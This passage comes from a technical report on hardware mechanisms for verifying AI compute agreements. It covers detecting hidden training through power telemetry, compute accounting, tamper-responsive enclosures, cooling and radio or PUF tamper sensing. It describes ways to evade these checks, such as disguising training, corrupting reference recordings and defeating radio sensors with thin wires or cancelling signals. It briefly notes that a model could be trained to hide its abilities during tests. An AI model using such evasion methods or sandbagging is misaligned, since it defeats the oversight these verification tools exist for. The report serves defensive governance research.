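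A long delay would also keep honest developers from training on recent data unless an auditor had cleared it. Much shorter delays might stop an operator from splitting one run among clusters that work at the same time, because those clusters would have to exchange data constantly. Petrie and Aarne think even a few seconds could slow such a scheme considerably. The interlock could impose the delay by holding the data in its buffer.

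These measures produce a count for one model. A developer that wants to prove it trained no other model above the cap has to account for everything its chips did. Petrie and colleagues call this compute accounting. The receipts for all declared work must add up to the data centre's full capacity, including idle time. The other parties also need a way to check that chips declared as serving users were doing so.

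### Four ways to check more complex rules

A short log on each device contains all the information needed to check a FLOP cap. Checking a rule that bans a certain training method, or requires a safety test halfway through a run, takes information about what the chips were computing. Petrie and Aarne compare four approaches.

| Approach | What the guarantee processor does | What the developer must do | Main weakness |
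|---|---|---|---|
| Logs for auditors | Stores hashes of the memory at random moments | Show auditors the matching memory contents, code and data | Exposes secrets and takes up skilled auditors' time |
| Automatic classification | Looks for patterns in power use, memory use and network traffic | Little or nothing | Can flag honest work and miss violations |
| Declared compute graph | Compares a list of operations with what the chip does | Declare every operation | Needs years of research and produces very large logs |
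| Restricted framework | Accepts only commands from an approved set | Adapt its software to those commands | Limits what developers can do, and may contain bugs |

Auditing logs needs the least new technology. To protect secrets, developers could keep the logs on site and open them only after an accident, like an aircraft's black box, or regulators could receive them after a set delay. A restricted framework makes some checks trivial. For example, if developers have to enter the number of layers before training starts, the processor can check a limit on model size just by reading the settings.

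### Recognising training

Several groups tested automatic classification in 2026, mostly to detect whether a chip is training a model. To train a model, a chip runs it forwards, works backwards to find how each weight should change, and updates the weights. Answering a user's question needs only the forward run, so the extra steps in training leave a pattern in the chip's power use.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Over 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. On the hardest cases of disguised training, which they had left out when building the classifier, accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent. About 3 per cent of honest runs triggered a false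 alarm, which would mean some 3,000 false alarms in one round of checks on 100,000 chips. The results also assume that the owner cannot falsify the readings, which a flexHEG would be well suited to protect.

With an external sensor, the processor would not have to rely on the chip's own readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 GPU. They distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models the classifier had not seen. They then tried four ways of disguising training. The classifier caught at least 99 per cent of cases for three of them and 48 to 88 per cent for the fourth. Adding a test for the brief dip in power during a weight update raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98 per cent. The disguises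 also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so a run would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long.

Both of these classifiers learned from examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the work that an operator had declared and flagged anything that looked different. On one H200, this method found all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day's recording, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. It needs no examples of cheating, but if the operator corrupts the reference recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without raising any alarm. The model in these tests had only 168 million parameters, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the detector.

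*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) extends the idea to a passive power meter outside the chips, which can detect synchronised training hidden in a workload declared as inference. Methods like these could support compute accounting by testing a claim that chips only serve users, but they do not measure how many operations went into training a model.

Petrie and Aarne expect that an overt adversary could keep changing a forbidden workload until a classifier accepts it. A covert adversary takes a greater risk, because inspectors can later run a newer classifier on the old logs. Keeping the classifier secret would help, but it would be hard to hide it from a state, and secrecy would be incompatible with agreements that require an open mechanism.

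### Declaring the work and checking a sample

Petrie and Aarne would put the most ambitious research effort into declared compute graphs, which list each operation and data transfer that led to a result. Developers could declare the graph before the job starts or step by step as it runs. An advance declaration lets the processor reject a forbidden job before it begins, but it cannot easily describe models that choose their next step according to the data. Under Rice's theorem, no general procedure can settle every question about a program's behaviour from its code, though Petrie and Aarne are unsure how much this matters for AI workloads. A step-by-step record avoids this limit because it lists only what the chips did.

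Petrie and Aarne assume that each accelerator runs ten kernels (small programs that each do one calculation) per second and that the log uses a kilobyte to describe each kernel. The combined log for 100,000 accelerators would then grow by 1 GB per second. For a million accelerators it would grow by 10 GB per second, which is faster than a solid-state drive can write. No single device could keep the whole log, so each device would have to check its own part and pass on a summary.

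The processor also has to confirm that the declaration is true. It could recompute a random sample of the results, but honest results do not always match exactly. Computers round after nearly every addition, so the order of additions in a long sum can change its last digits, and different chips add in different orders. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that a correct computation may therefore fail an exact comparison when an auditor repeats it on other hardware. *DiFR* (2025) adds that the order can depend on how busy a server is. A guarantee processor would face this problem constantly, since it is a different kind of chip from the accelerator it checks. It would have to either tolerate small differences, which would leave some room for cheating, or require a fixed order of calculation.

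A fixed order has worked for a complete training run. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.61 billion parameters on 48 H100s, using a library of fixed-order operations described in *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025). Anyone can repeat any of the run's 80,957 training steps on a single device, even one of a different make, and get the same bits.

Training was about five times slower than with ordinary optimised software, and 6.7 times slower when the system also hashed its state after every step, as it did in the real run. Petrie and Aarne's most generous guess is that owners would tolerate 20 per cent extra cost. The run was also small, at roughly 3 × 10^21 operations, about one thirty-thousandth of a 10^26 cap. Its published speeds suggest that the log estimate is too low for small models, because each GPU would perform several hundred matrix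 multiplications per second with ordinary software, instead of ten. Larger models use larger multiplications, so they need fewer log entries.

If the developer commits to a starting state and a sequence of data, an auditor can repeat a short stretch of the run and expect nearly the same result. The starting state matters because, as *SciCheck* (2026) points out, two honest runs with different random starting points produce different models, so repeating the procedure from a new start proves little. By the formula for random checks, repeating 3,200 of OPEN-1B's steps, about 4 per cent of the run, would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing a developer who had falsified one step in a thousand. A single false step would usually go undetected. Random checks therefore suit a FLOP cap, because hiding a large amount of computation means falsifying a large part of the record. They suit rules about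 a model's behaviour less well because, as Donaghy and colleagues note, a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor.

A matching result also does not prove that the chips did the declared work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets two tests. Running the declared workload must produce the claimed result, and it must be infeasible to prepare such a declaration without having done the work. Compute accounting helps with the second test by limiting the spare computing power available to prepare a false record.

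### What the chip cannot determine

Even a perfect record of a computation does not show its purpose or who will benefit from it, and it may not cover the whole AI system. A mixture-of-experts system contains several neural networks and sends each input to one or a few of them. If the networks exchange little data, a developer could train each as a separate model below the cap, and no device could easily detect that they belong together. Petrie and colleagues expect smaller modules to perform worse, so a lower cap could still restrain the whole system. They also suggest that developers report basic facts about their training runs, so that a regulator could notice many similar runs happening at the same time.

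If a model leaves the sealed devices unencrypted, people can train it further on ordinary chips, where no guarantee processor counts the added computation. Petrie and colleagues think this extra training is somewhat unlikely to improve a model more than another tenfold increase in computing power would. They recommend setting the threshold for releasing models low enough to allow for this improvement.

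Safety rules are even harder to check without a precise definition of a safe model. A guarantee processor might confirm that a developer used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, but Petrie and colleagues doubt that this alone would be very useful. They see more promise in running tests inside the sealed devices, which would hide the model from the evaluator and the questions from the developer. But a developer could still train a model to hide its abilities during tests, and they think this would be very difficult to rule out without exposing how the developer trained it.

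## What do certified security modules show about resisting tampering?

A flexHEG has to keep its signing key from the person who owns the device. Banks and governments have faced a similar problem for decades, and they buy sealed computers called hardware security modules (HSMs) to deal with it. An HSM stores cryptographic keys and uses them on request. A bank's server might send it a payment message and get back a signature, but the key never leaves the box. IBM's security policy for one HSM, available from the sec-certs database of certified products, describes a general-purpose computer that retains its secrets "despite foreseeable physical or logical attacks". A flexHEG's secure enclosure would have to give a much larger machine the same protection.

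### How the box protects a key

An HSM typically keeps its most important keys in memory that loses its contents without power. A battery powers this memory and the sensors while the module is unplugged. When a sensor detects possible tampering, the module overwrites the memory or cuts its power, erasing the keys within a fraction of a second.

The main sensor is a conductive mesh like the one proposed for flexHEGs. Its conductors fold back and forth so closely that a drill or probe can hardly pass without touching one. Some designs measure the mesh's capacitance instead of its resistance. Many makers also fill the module with potting, a hard opaque resin. Scraping or dissolving the resin is likely to damage the mesh embedded in it.

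Other sensors detect attacks that leave the mesh intact. Extreme cold can preserve the contents of memory after the power fails, so the module has to erase its keys before it gets that cold. Voltage sensors guard against the glitches that can defeat secure boot. Petrie and Aarne add sensors for radiation, lasers and sudden changes in temperature. They suggest letting each of several sensors trigger the response independently, so that an attacker cannot disable the whole system at one point.

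A module can lock after an alarm instead of erasing its keys. According to Thales's manual, *Tamper Protection*, one of its HSMs stays locked until the appropriate authority clears the alarm or someone resets the module.

A physically unclonable function (PUF) could replace the battery. It derives a key from small manufacturing differences that nobody can copy, such as the electrical properties of the mesh. The device measures the mesh each time it needs the key, and a hole in the mesh changes the measurement, so the device can't produce the right key. Petrie and Aarne note that detecting a hole this way may take seconds, while active sensors can respond in about a millisecond. An attacker might also use a probe to read the key as it passes through the chip's wiring during use. Losing the key disables an accelerator only if the accelerator needs something encrypted with that key, such as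 its firmware. If one employee of the manufacturer leaked an unencrypted copy of the firmware, an attacker could use it on every device.

### The four levels

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the security standard for cryptographic modules in federal use. The current version, FIPS 140-3, has four levels and covers eleven areas, including physical security. According to Entrust's *What Is FIPS 140-3?*, the requirements come mostly from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790.

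| Level | Physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components |
| 2 | An opaque covering, with seals, coatings or locks that show signs of tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or hard coating, erasure of unprotected keys when someone opens a cover, and protection against or testing under abnormal temperature and voltage |
| 4 | Detection of penetration from any direction with immediate erasure, an active response to abnormal temperature and voltage, and protection against deliberately induced faults |

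In this report's terms, Level 2 is tamper-evident and Level 4 is tamper-responsive. Level 3 is partly tamper-responsive, because it requires erasure when someone opens a cover but not when someone drills through a wall.

A module's overall level is the lowest it reaches in any area, so its physical security level can be higher. *Cryptographic Testing*, a list from the testing laboratory atsec, includes several versions of Apple's Secure Key Store rated Level 2 overall and Level 3 for physical security.

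To obtain a certificate, the maker hires an accredited laboratory, which compares the device with its design documents and runs the tests in a companion standard, ISO/IEC 24759. At the upper levels of physical security, testers try to get through the enclosure. They also raise and lower the temperature and voltage beyond the normal range and check that the module shuts down or erases its keys. The laboratory then sends its report to NIST and its Canadian counterpart for review.

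The consultancy ABI Research estimates in *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* that a FIPS 140-3 certificate can easily cost $200,000 or more and take 18 to 30 months. The cost would hardly matter to a flexHEG project, but a maker that started in January 2027 would get its certificate between July 2028 and July 2029, after the date by which Petrie and Aarne want large-scale deployment.

### What a certificate leaves open

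A Level 4 certificate does not measure how much money, time or skill an attacker would need. NIST calls its levels "qualitative", and a module either meets the requirements or does not. Treaty designers would want to know what resources it takes to break each device, because that determines whether a state could break its whole stock of chips. Common Criteria, another certification scheme, scores attacks by the time, expertise and equipment they require.

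The 2001 version of NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules*, under which the best-known Level 4 devices were certified, applies to "sensitive but unclassified information", so it was not written for a state's most valuable secrets.

A certificate covers only particular versions of the hardware and firmware, which is awkward for a device whose rules can be updated. IBM's policy for its 4770 module, also available from sec-certs, says the validation covers fixed configurations and "does not allow firmware updates". NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023) for that module records one revision, 19 months after the first validation. A flexHEG whose firmware expires every three months would need six to ten new versions in the time it takes to certify one.

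The designers could certify the enclosure and the start-up firmware once and leave the ruleset outside the certificate, but an attack on an older IBM coprocessor shows the risk. In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge extracted keys from an IBM 4758, whose hardware had the top rating, without opening it. They exploited weaknesses in the commands that the banking software inside it accepted. The certificate covered the hardware and the start-up firmware but not that software, which IBM later corrected.

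A guarantee processor would have a more complicated interface than a bank's HSM. It would accept cluster maps, logs, software and training data from an owner who may be trying to deceive it. The rules would therefore need a separate review for loopholes, no matter how good the enclosure is.

### Who holds the top rating

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices certified at Level 4 overall, sold by IBM and Private Machines, a small company in New York. Those certificates lapsed on 21 September 2026, when NIST moved all validations under the old standard, FIPS 140-2, to a historical list. The expiry was administrative and does not imply that anyone found a flaw. Agencies may still buy and use the modules for existing systems.

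IBM has earned Level 4 certification for several generations of coprocessors, including the 4767, 4768, 4769 and 4770. The 4770 is a PCIe card that runs its firmware inside a tamper-responsive boundary. On 30 November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* showed two versions of it under review for the new standard. The list does not include the level IBM is seeking.

Private Machines has sealed a complete small server. NIST's *Certificate #3932* (2021) for the company's ENFORCER R1 describes a Level 4 enclosure that erases the module's secrets immediately after physical tampering. The hardware codes on the certificate look like the names of compact Supermicro server boards, whose processors use far less power than an AI accelerator. CyberSecTools' *Private Machines Inc* reports that the R1's successor, the R2, can run ordinary operating systems and applications inside the sealed boundary.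 That makes it the certified module most similar to a flexHEG, although it contains a general-purpose computer rather than a cluster of accelerators.

It is unclear whether the R2 itself is certified. It was in the queue for FIPS 140-3 in September, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), but no longer appeared on NIST's list at the end of November. It may have passed or dropped out, or it may be one of the nine entries that NIST does not display. CyberSecTools calls the company a maker of FIPS 140-3 Level 4 modules, but describes the R2 only as "engineered to meet" that level.

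Level 4 is rare. In the recent part of atsec's list, which has more than 200 certificates, only IBM's 4769 and 4770 have it. The security processor in AMD's Turin server chips has Level 1, and Nvidia had a security module for its Vera processor in the September queue, at an unstated level. Makers of AI hardware therefore already use this certification system, if not yet its highest level.

### From a key store to an AI server

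The certificates for the IBM and Private Machines devices don't list power use or prices, but figures for other HSMs suggest roughly how much power such devices use. Tom's Hardware's *Marvell Unveils LiquidSecurity 2 HSM* gives 35 to 50 watts for a card used in cloud data centres, and Futurex lists a maximum of 91 watts for one of its modules. An Nvidia B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts, at least 13 times as much. Potting and a closed mesh can surround a module that runs at tens of watts, but an accelerator needs a path through its protection for coolant or air.

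| Feature | Certified modules | Sealed accelerators | Does the precedent apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Tens of watts in typical products | Up to 1,200 W per B200 | No |
| Size | A card or small server | From one chip to a rack of 72 | Partly |
| Connectors | A few, fairly slow | Many, very fast | Partly |
| Servicing | Replace the whole module | Frequent faults in expensive hardware | Poorly |
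| Number of units | Few at each site | Thousands at each site | Poorly |
| Value of one breach | Often very high | High for stolen models, low for evading a cap | Depends on the rule |
| Attacker | Thieves and dishonest staff | Possibly the state that owns the device | Poorly |

Every cable that crosses the enclosure needs an opening that an attacker cannot use. Marvell's card has an eight-lane PCIe 4.0 connection, which carries about 32 GB/s counting both directions. NVLink on an H100 carries nearly 30 times as much. If the enclosure surrounds a whole rack, these fast links can stay inside, and only power, cooling and slower network connections have to cross the boundary.

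A larger enclosure is harder to service. When an HSM fails, its owner can restore the keys to another from a protected backup and discard the old one without opening it. Discarding sealed accelerators in the same way would be expensive because they fail so often. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's 54-day training run on 16,000 H100s, which had 466 interruptions. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78 per cent of the unexpected ones. If nearly all the interruptions were unexpected, the rate was about one hardware problem per accelerator every six or seven years. At that rate, a sealed tray of four would have one about every 20 months, and a sealed rack of 72 about every five weeks. A restart clears some faults, but others need a new part. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so the enclosure can stay closed after a few failures.

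Batteries are easier to deal with. Futurex lets customers replace its module's battery, fans and power supplies themselves, and Petrie and Aarne say a flexHEG's battery could also sit outside the enclosure.

Owners with more devices will also get more false alarms. If each of an owner's 100,000 enclosures raised one every hundred years on average, the owner would get about 1,000 a year. In a verification-only configuration, the device would lose its signing key each time, and someone would have to inspect it and issue a new key. Few owners would accept that rate if every alarm destroyed an accelerator.

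The large number of AI chips helps the defender in one respect. A single hardware security module may hold the key to an entire payment system, so one successful attack can be worth years of effort. The same can be true of stealing model weights. But a state that wants to evade a cap on training needs thousands of working chips, so it has to repeat the attack on each enclosure unless it finds a flaw in the firmware. If opening one enclosure took a team a week, 50 teams would need 38 years to open 100,000, so even a moderately strong enclosure could make cheating impractical. With 1,000 teams, though, it would take less than two years, and a state might well consider that worthwhile.

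Petrie and Aarne point out that nobody has published a break of the current IBM or Private Machines enclosures. This is weak evidence about state attackers, who would have good reason to keep a working method secret. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they find the cost per device hard to estimate. They also suspect the makers rely partly on keeping their designs secret. Rival governments that have to trust a flexHEG would want to inspect its design, so its makers would have to give up some of that protection.

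Hardware security modules (HSMs) are a better precedent for verification than for enforcement because they protect information. Once an HSM erases its keys, a thief has only ordinary electronics. An AI chip without its keys can still train a model, so enforcement also requires disabling the chip.

When an HSM's battery runs out, its keys are lost, which is inconvenient but safe. But an enclosure that has to destroy a chip needs power to do so, and an attacker could wait until the battery is dead. The device would therefore have to disable the accelerator while it still had enough charge, even if the owner had only left it in storage too long.

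The guarantee processor suits existing HSM technology better than the accelerator does. It can be small and use little power, and in a network card it would have roughly the same form as IBM's coprocessor. A Level 4 enclosure around that card could protect the signing key, the logs and the rule-checking code. But the enclosure would not stop the owner from connecting the accelerator to a different card.

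## Can hardware that gives off kilowatts of heat be sealed?

An enclosure is easiest to defend if nothing passes through its walls, but an accelerator takes in electricity, exchanges data and gives off heat. A manufacturer can build copper conductors and connectors into the wall without leaving a gap, and encryption protects the data once it is outside. The wires still need filters to block voltage glitches and to keep attackers from spying on the chip's power use. Heat is harder to handle because the usual cooling methods push air or liquid through the enclosure.

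### How much heat has to get out

Accelerators have become hotter since Petrie and Aarne put Nvidia's B200 at 1,200 watts (W). Lenovo lists 1,400 W for the B200's successor, the B300, and 135 kilowatts (kW) for a GB300 rack, which holds 72 of them, with peaks of 155 kW. The older GB200 rack uses about 120 kW, according to Nvidia's *Hardware*. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* describes cooling sized for 227 kW per rack. Tom's Hardware reports that each package of the planned Rubin Ultra will give off 3,600 W.

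One equation gives the amount of coolant a machine needs:

power = mass flow × specific heat capacity × temperature rise

A kilogram of water absorbs about 4,186 joules for each degree Celsius it warms. Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* reports that coolant enters Rubin servers at up to 45 °C and leaves at roughly 55 °C, so a 10-degree rise is realistic. At that rise, a 120 kW rack needs 120,000 ÷ (4,186 × 10) ≈ 2.9 kg of water per second, or just under 3 litres.

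| Rack of 72 | Heat | Heat divided by 72 | Water for a 10-degree rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 120 kW | 1.7 kW | 2.9 kg/s |
| GB300 | 135 kW | 1.9 kW | 3.2 kg/s |
| Vera Rubin | 227 kW (cooling capacity) | 3.2 kW | 5.4 kg/s |

The last column assumes that pure water carries away all the heat. Nvidia's coolant is a quarter propylene glycol, which holds less heat than water, so the real flow would be slightly higher.

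Air cooling needs much larger openings than water cooling, and these are far harder to protect. Air absorbs only about 1,005 joules per kilogram per degree, and a cubic metre weighs about 1.2 kg. A board with one 1,200 W accelerator would need 0.12 kg of air per second, or about 100 litres, for the same 10-degree rise. At 5 metres per second, that air needs an inlet of 200 square centimetres and an outlet at least as large. Water could remove the same heat at 29 millilitres per second, through inlet and outlet pipes about 6 millimetres wide if it flows at 1 metre per second.

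When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, most data centres still used fans, and even liquid-cooled racks needed some air. In Lenovo's GB300 rack, liquid cools the processors, but about 10 per cent of the heat, or 13.5 kW, still goes into the air. Removing it takes more than a cubic metre of air per second. Each tray has eight pairs of fans.

Nvidia's Rubin generation has no fans. Liquid cools every chip and networking component, and the servers have sealed front panels where air-cooled ones have perforated covers. Nvidia made the change to save energy and space, but it also removes the largest openings a secure enclosure would have had to protect. Older hardware and air-cooled accelerators from other makers still have these openings.

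### Where to put the boundary

Petrie and Aarne consider enclosures of every size from a single chip to a whole data centre, and the table compares five of them. A cold plate is a metal block that sits directly on a chip and has channels for coolant.

| Boundary | Where heat or coolant crosses | What must be encrypted | How owners service it | What one breach exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Through a thin barrier to a cold plate outside | All data leaving the package | Replace the chip | One accelerator |
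| Board | Two narrow pipes, or large air vents | NVLink and network traffic | Replace the board | One or two accelerators |
| Tray | Two pipe couplings | NVLink and network traffic | Swap the tray for a spare | Four accelerators |
| Rack | The rack's main pipes | Traffic leaving the rack | Use spare accelerators inside, or open it under supervision | 72 accelerators |
| Data hall | The building's water pipes | Traffic leaving the hall | Technicians work inside | Thousands of accelerators |

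A chip-sized enclosure has the smallest attack surface, and the manufacturer can add it early in the supply chain. But designers have to fit it to each accelerator model, and it depends on encrypting every fast link. Larger enclosures are quicker to develop because they don't have to fit particular components as closely. Petrie and Aarne suggest matching them to standard tray or rack dimensions.

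The tray is a convenient compromise because manufacturers already treat it as a replaceable unit. Coolant passes through quick-release couplings at the back, a metal bar supplies power at about 50 volts, and connectors carry the NVLink traffic. A GB300 tray has four GPUs at 1,400 W each and two main processors at 300 W each, so its coolant must remove about 6.2 kW of heat. If the water warms by 10 degrees, this takes 0.15 litres per second, which fits through a pipe about 14 millimetres wide.

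A rack-sized enclosure keeps all the NVLink traffic inside, but a single breach exposes much more computing power than breaching a sealed tray or chip would. To get the capacity of one Vera Rubin rack, an attacker would have to open one rack-sized enclosure, 18 sealed trays or 72 sealed chips. The larger enclosure also has more surface where a flaw could occur.

If the secure enclosure is a whole data hall, cooling and maintenance hardly change, but every technician with access works inside it. Security therefore depends on guards, cameras and searches as much as on the walls. Enclosing the whole hall is also less suitable for enforcing an agreement, because a government that decides to break it can send its own staff into the hall.

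The boundaries can be nested. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which covers protecting valuable AI models, calls for secure entry vestibules, radio shielding for the building and shielded racks. It also requires accelerators that protect a model even if the server is compromised or someone attacks the hardware. Data arrives encrypted, and only the accelerator decrypts it. An intruder who gets through the outer boundaries still has to defeat the chip's own protection. Petrie and Aarne recommend a similar combination, partly because an outer enclosure makes it harder to bring precision tools close to a chip.

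### Getting heat through the wall

One design puts the barrier between the chip and its cold plate, so all the coolant stays outside. Petrie and Aarne say this barrier must be very thin and conduct heat very well. The temperature difference across a layer equals the power times the thickness, divided by the conductivity times the area. Polyimide, the plastic film in many security meshes, has a conductivity of about 0.2 watts per metre per degree. If 1,400 W leaves through 16 square centimetres of silicon, a polyimide layer only 0.1 millimetres thick would need a difference of more than 400 degrees, which would destroy the chip. Silicon conducts heat several hundred times better, so a silicon layer of the same thickness would add less than one degree, plus whatever the bond between the layers adds.

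A conventional mesh therefore can't go under the cold plate, but a silicon sensor might. In November 2026, AMD announced tamper-resistant Versal chips that have a second piece of silicon, full of sensors, bonded across the whole back of the main die (Sugue, 2026, *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security*). The chip will not start if someone damages or removes this protective die. The back matters because wiring covers the front of a modern chip, and researchers have already bypassed a chip's tamper detection by probing it from the back.

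AMD's design also detects voltage glitches, including simultaneous glitches on two supply lines, and supports quantum-resistant signatures. AMD calls the chips the first programmable chips of their type with built-in protection against physical attacks on the back of the chip. They are embedded processors for customers in defence, finance, networking and infrastructure, with less than a fifth of the H100's listed speed on 8-bit integers. They don't show that the method works at 1,400 W, but they could be useful as guarantee processors because they combine ordinary processor cores with programmable logic. AMD expects to supply samples in the second half of 2027 and start production in the first half of 2028, too late for Petrie and Aarne's target of large-scale deployment by 2027.

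A second design lets air or liquid pass through the wall but gives a probe no straight path. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the opening with metal-coated foam and using radio waves to detect changes in its shape. This might suit existing air-cooled machines, but foam resists the flow, so fans or pumps have to work harder, and dust or deposits could gradually block it. Liquid is also a problem because water strongly absorbs radio waves at the frequencies published prototypes use.

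In the third design, coolant circulates in a closed loop inside the enclosure and passes its heat through a metal heat exchanger to a second loop outside. No fluid crosses the wall. The disadvantage is that the inner coolant must be warmer than the outside water, because heat flows only from a warmer liquid to a cooler one. If the exchanger needs a difference of 5 degrees and the outside water arrives at 45 °C, the inner coolant reaches the chips at 50 °C. To keep the inner coolant at 45 °C, the owner has to supply water at 40 °C and, in a hot climate, run chillers more often.

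The heat exchanger need not be large. A compact plate exchanger transfers very roughly 5,000 W per square metre for each degree of temperature difference, so with a difference of about 5 degrees, a 6.2 kW tray would need about a quarter of a square metre of thin stacked plates. The inner loop also needs its own pump, and a leak or pump failure would disable the whole sealed unit.

This design is easiest to apply to a rack, since data centres already use coolant distribution units to connect the coolant loop in the racks to the building's cooling system. Lenovo offers the option of putting this unit inside the rack. An enclosure around the rack and its distribution unit would contain the whole inner loop and use mostly existing parts.

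### Detecting intruders by radio

A mesh has to cover every wall, so it becomes expensive and fragile as the enclosure grows. Radio sensing can cover a large space with a few antennas. A transmitter inside a metal case sends signals over a range of frequencies, and a receiver records how they arrive after bouncing off the walls and components. The system stores this pattern as a reference. Even a thin metal needle changes the reflections, and the system raises an alarm when a later reading differs too much from the reference.

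*Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a robot that lowered needles through holes drilled in the lid. In an empty metal box, the system detected needles 0.1 millimetres thick once they were 16 millimetres deep. The next test inserted a needle 1 millimetre thick to a depth of 40 millimetres in a working server. It lasted ten days, with the processor switching between idle and full load about every three hours. With the threshold set to avoid all false alarms, the system detected 114 to 116 of 117 insertions. Radio chips costing less than $5 detected only 90 to 108.

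The good result depended on ignoring the 30 per cent of frequencies that varied most during normal operation. It also applies only to the part of the server that the two antennas covered well. If the system had missed every needle outside that part, its detection rate across all 170 positions the robot could reach would have been about 68 per cent. More antennas could cover the remaining positions.

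The absence of false alarms is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Staat and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing the readings. Even an independent ten-day test on one server could not show whether false alarms would occur once a year or once a century.

Fans interfere with tamper detection much more than changes in temperature do. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025), Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues repeated the experiment in a desktop computer, using a narrower frequency band and a needle 0.3 millimetres thick. When they set the alarm threshold with a fan off and then turned the fan on, 83 per cent of normal readings triggered an alarm. Raising the threshold removed the false alarms, but the system then missed 77 per cent of the needles.

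A panel of 64 small reflectors, each of which could reflect the signal in two ways, improved this. A computer searched for a setting that made the fan's movement almost invisible to the receiver. False alarms fell to 2.4 per cent of readings, and 20 per cent of needles were missed. Setting the threshold while the fan was running removed the remaining false alarms but raised misses to 23 per cent. This is a large improvement, but an attacker who can try several positions would probably still find one that works. Fully liquid-cooled servers would avoid the problem, though pumps and moving coolant might cause a similar one.

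The panel also helps against an attacker who buys an identical computer, measures how a needle changes its signal, and then transmits a second signal into the target to cancel the change. If the reflectors switch among secret random settings, the attacker doesn't know which signal to send. In simulated attacks based on their measurements, Shaygan Tabar and colleagues could reduce missed intrusions to below 10 per cent at the frequencies the panel affected most.

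Neither experiment was a full attempt to defeat the system. Both used ready-made holes and metal needles, and kept the measuring equipment outside the case. Staat and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use a plastic needle to guide a very thin wire, which would disturb the radio waves less. Their system also detected almost nothing within about 10 millimetres of a wall, a serious weakness in a tray 44 millimetres high. A reading took a quarter of a second with laboratory equipment and 0.7 seconds with the cheap radios, so a fast attack might succeed before the next reading finished.

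### Using the enclosure as the key

With a physically unclonable function, damage to the wall changes the device's key, so no sensor has to run while the power is off. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) studied 50 flexible envelopes that wrap around a circuit board and 115 covers that protect one side. Each envelope contains two layers of 16 copper strips, 0.1 millimetres wide and 0.1 millimetres apart. Tiny manufacturing differences change how much charge the crossings between the strips can hold. The device compares pairs of crossings to get 128 values and turns these into a key.

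A hole 0.3 millimetres wide cuts two strips and removes about 80 of the estimated maximum of 560 bits of secret information. Heat also changes the measured values. Between 20 °C and 60 °C, most moved by up to 700 units on the researchers' scale and a few by up to 1,500, while ordinary measurement noise was about 129. The device needs error correction to recover the same key when it is warm, but too much correction will also let it recover the key after it has been drilled.

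Garb and colleagues designed a code to separate the two cases. In simulations with a 306-bit secret, an attacker who had drilled through the enclosure still had to guess the equivalent of a 100-bit key, which has far too many possibilities to try. This is promising for small circuit boards, but an accelerator would be a harsher environment. Rubin's coolant leaves at about 55 °C, close to the top of the tested range, and parts of the enclosure near the chips could be hotter. The device would have to derive the same key from a cold start and after hours of heavy work.

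Size is another obstacle. The envelope measures 18.5 by 9 centimetres, and the outside of a GB300 tray has nearly 50 times that area. The tray also needs openings for pipes and connectors. An envelope might suit the guarantee processor better, with other sensors protecting the tray around it.

Speed may be less of a problem than Petrie and Aarne feared when they wrote that deriving a key could take seconds. Garb and colleagues' circuit measured the whole cover in 50 milliseconds, but reconstructing the key takes additional time.

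### Disabling the accelerator

Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to disable an accelerator once a sensor detects tampering, with different consequences for a false alarm.

| Method | How it works | Can owners add it to existing chips? | Can they recover from a false alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased boot data | The device deletes a key or settings the accelerator needs to start | Possibly, with the manufacturer's help | Yes, if an authorised party restores the data |
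| Overvoltage | Stored electrical energy damages essential circuits | Yes | No |
| One-time fuses | Permanent changes in many places stop the chip from working | No | No |

They also mention a more experimental method, in which a reactive material on the chip produces enough heat to destroy it. Erasing boot data is the least dangerous choice, but a leaked copy of the data could be used to undo it. One-time fuses are harder to reverse because the chip's designers can spread them throughout the circuit.

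If each enclosure averaged one false alarm per century and responded by destroying its contents, an owner would lose about 5 per cent of its accelerators over five years, whether they were sealed singly or in racks of 72. That loss alone would use up the extra cost that Petrie and Aarne think owners would tolerate under regulation. Sealing whole racks would make losses rarer but each one much larger, since one faulty sensor could destroy all 72 accelerators.

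Using several independent sensors, as Petrie and Aarne recommend, can increase the number of false alarms. If each of five sensors gives one false alarm per century, the enclosure has one every 20 years on average. Requiring two sensors to agree would avoid most of these, but would also let through an attack that only one sensor detects.

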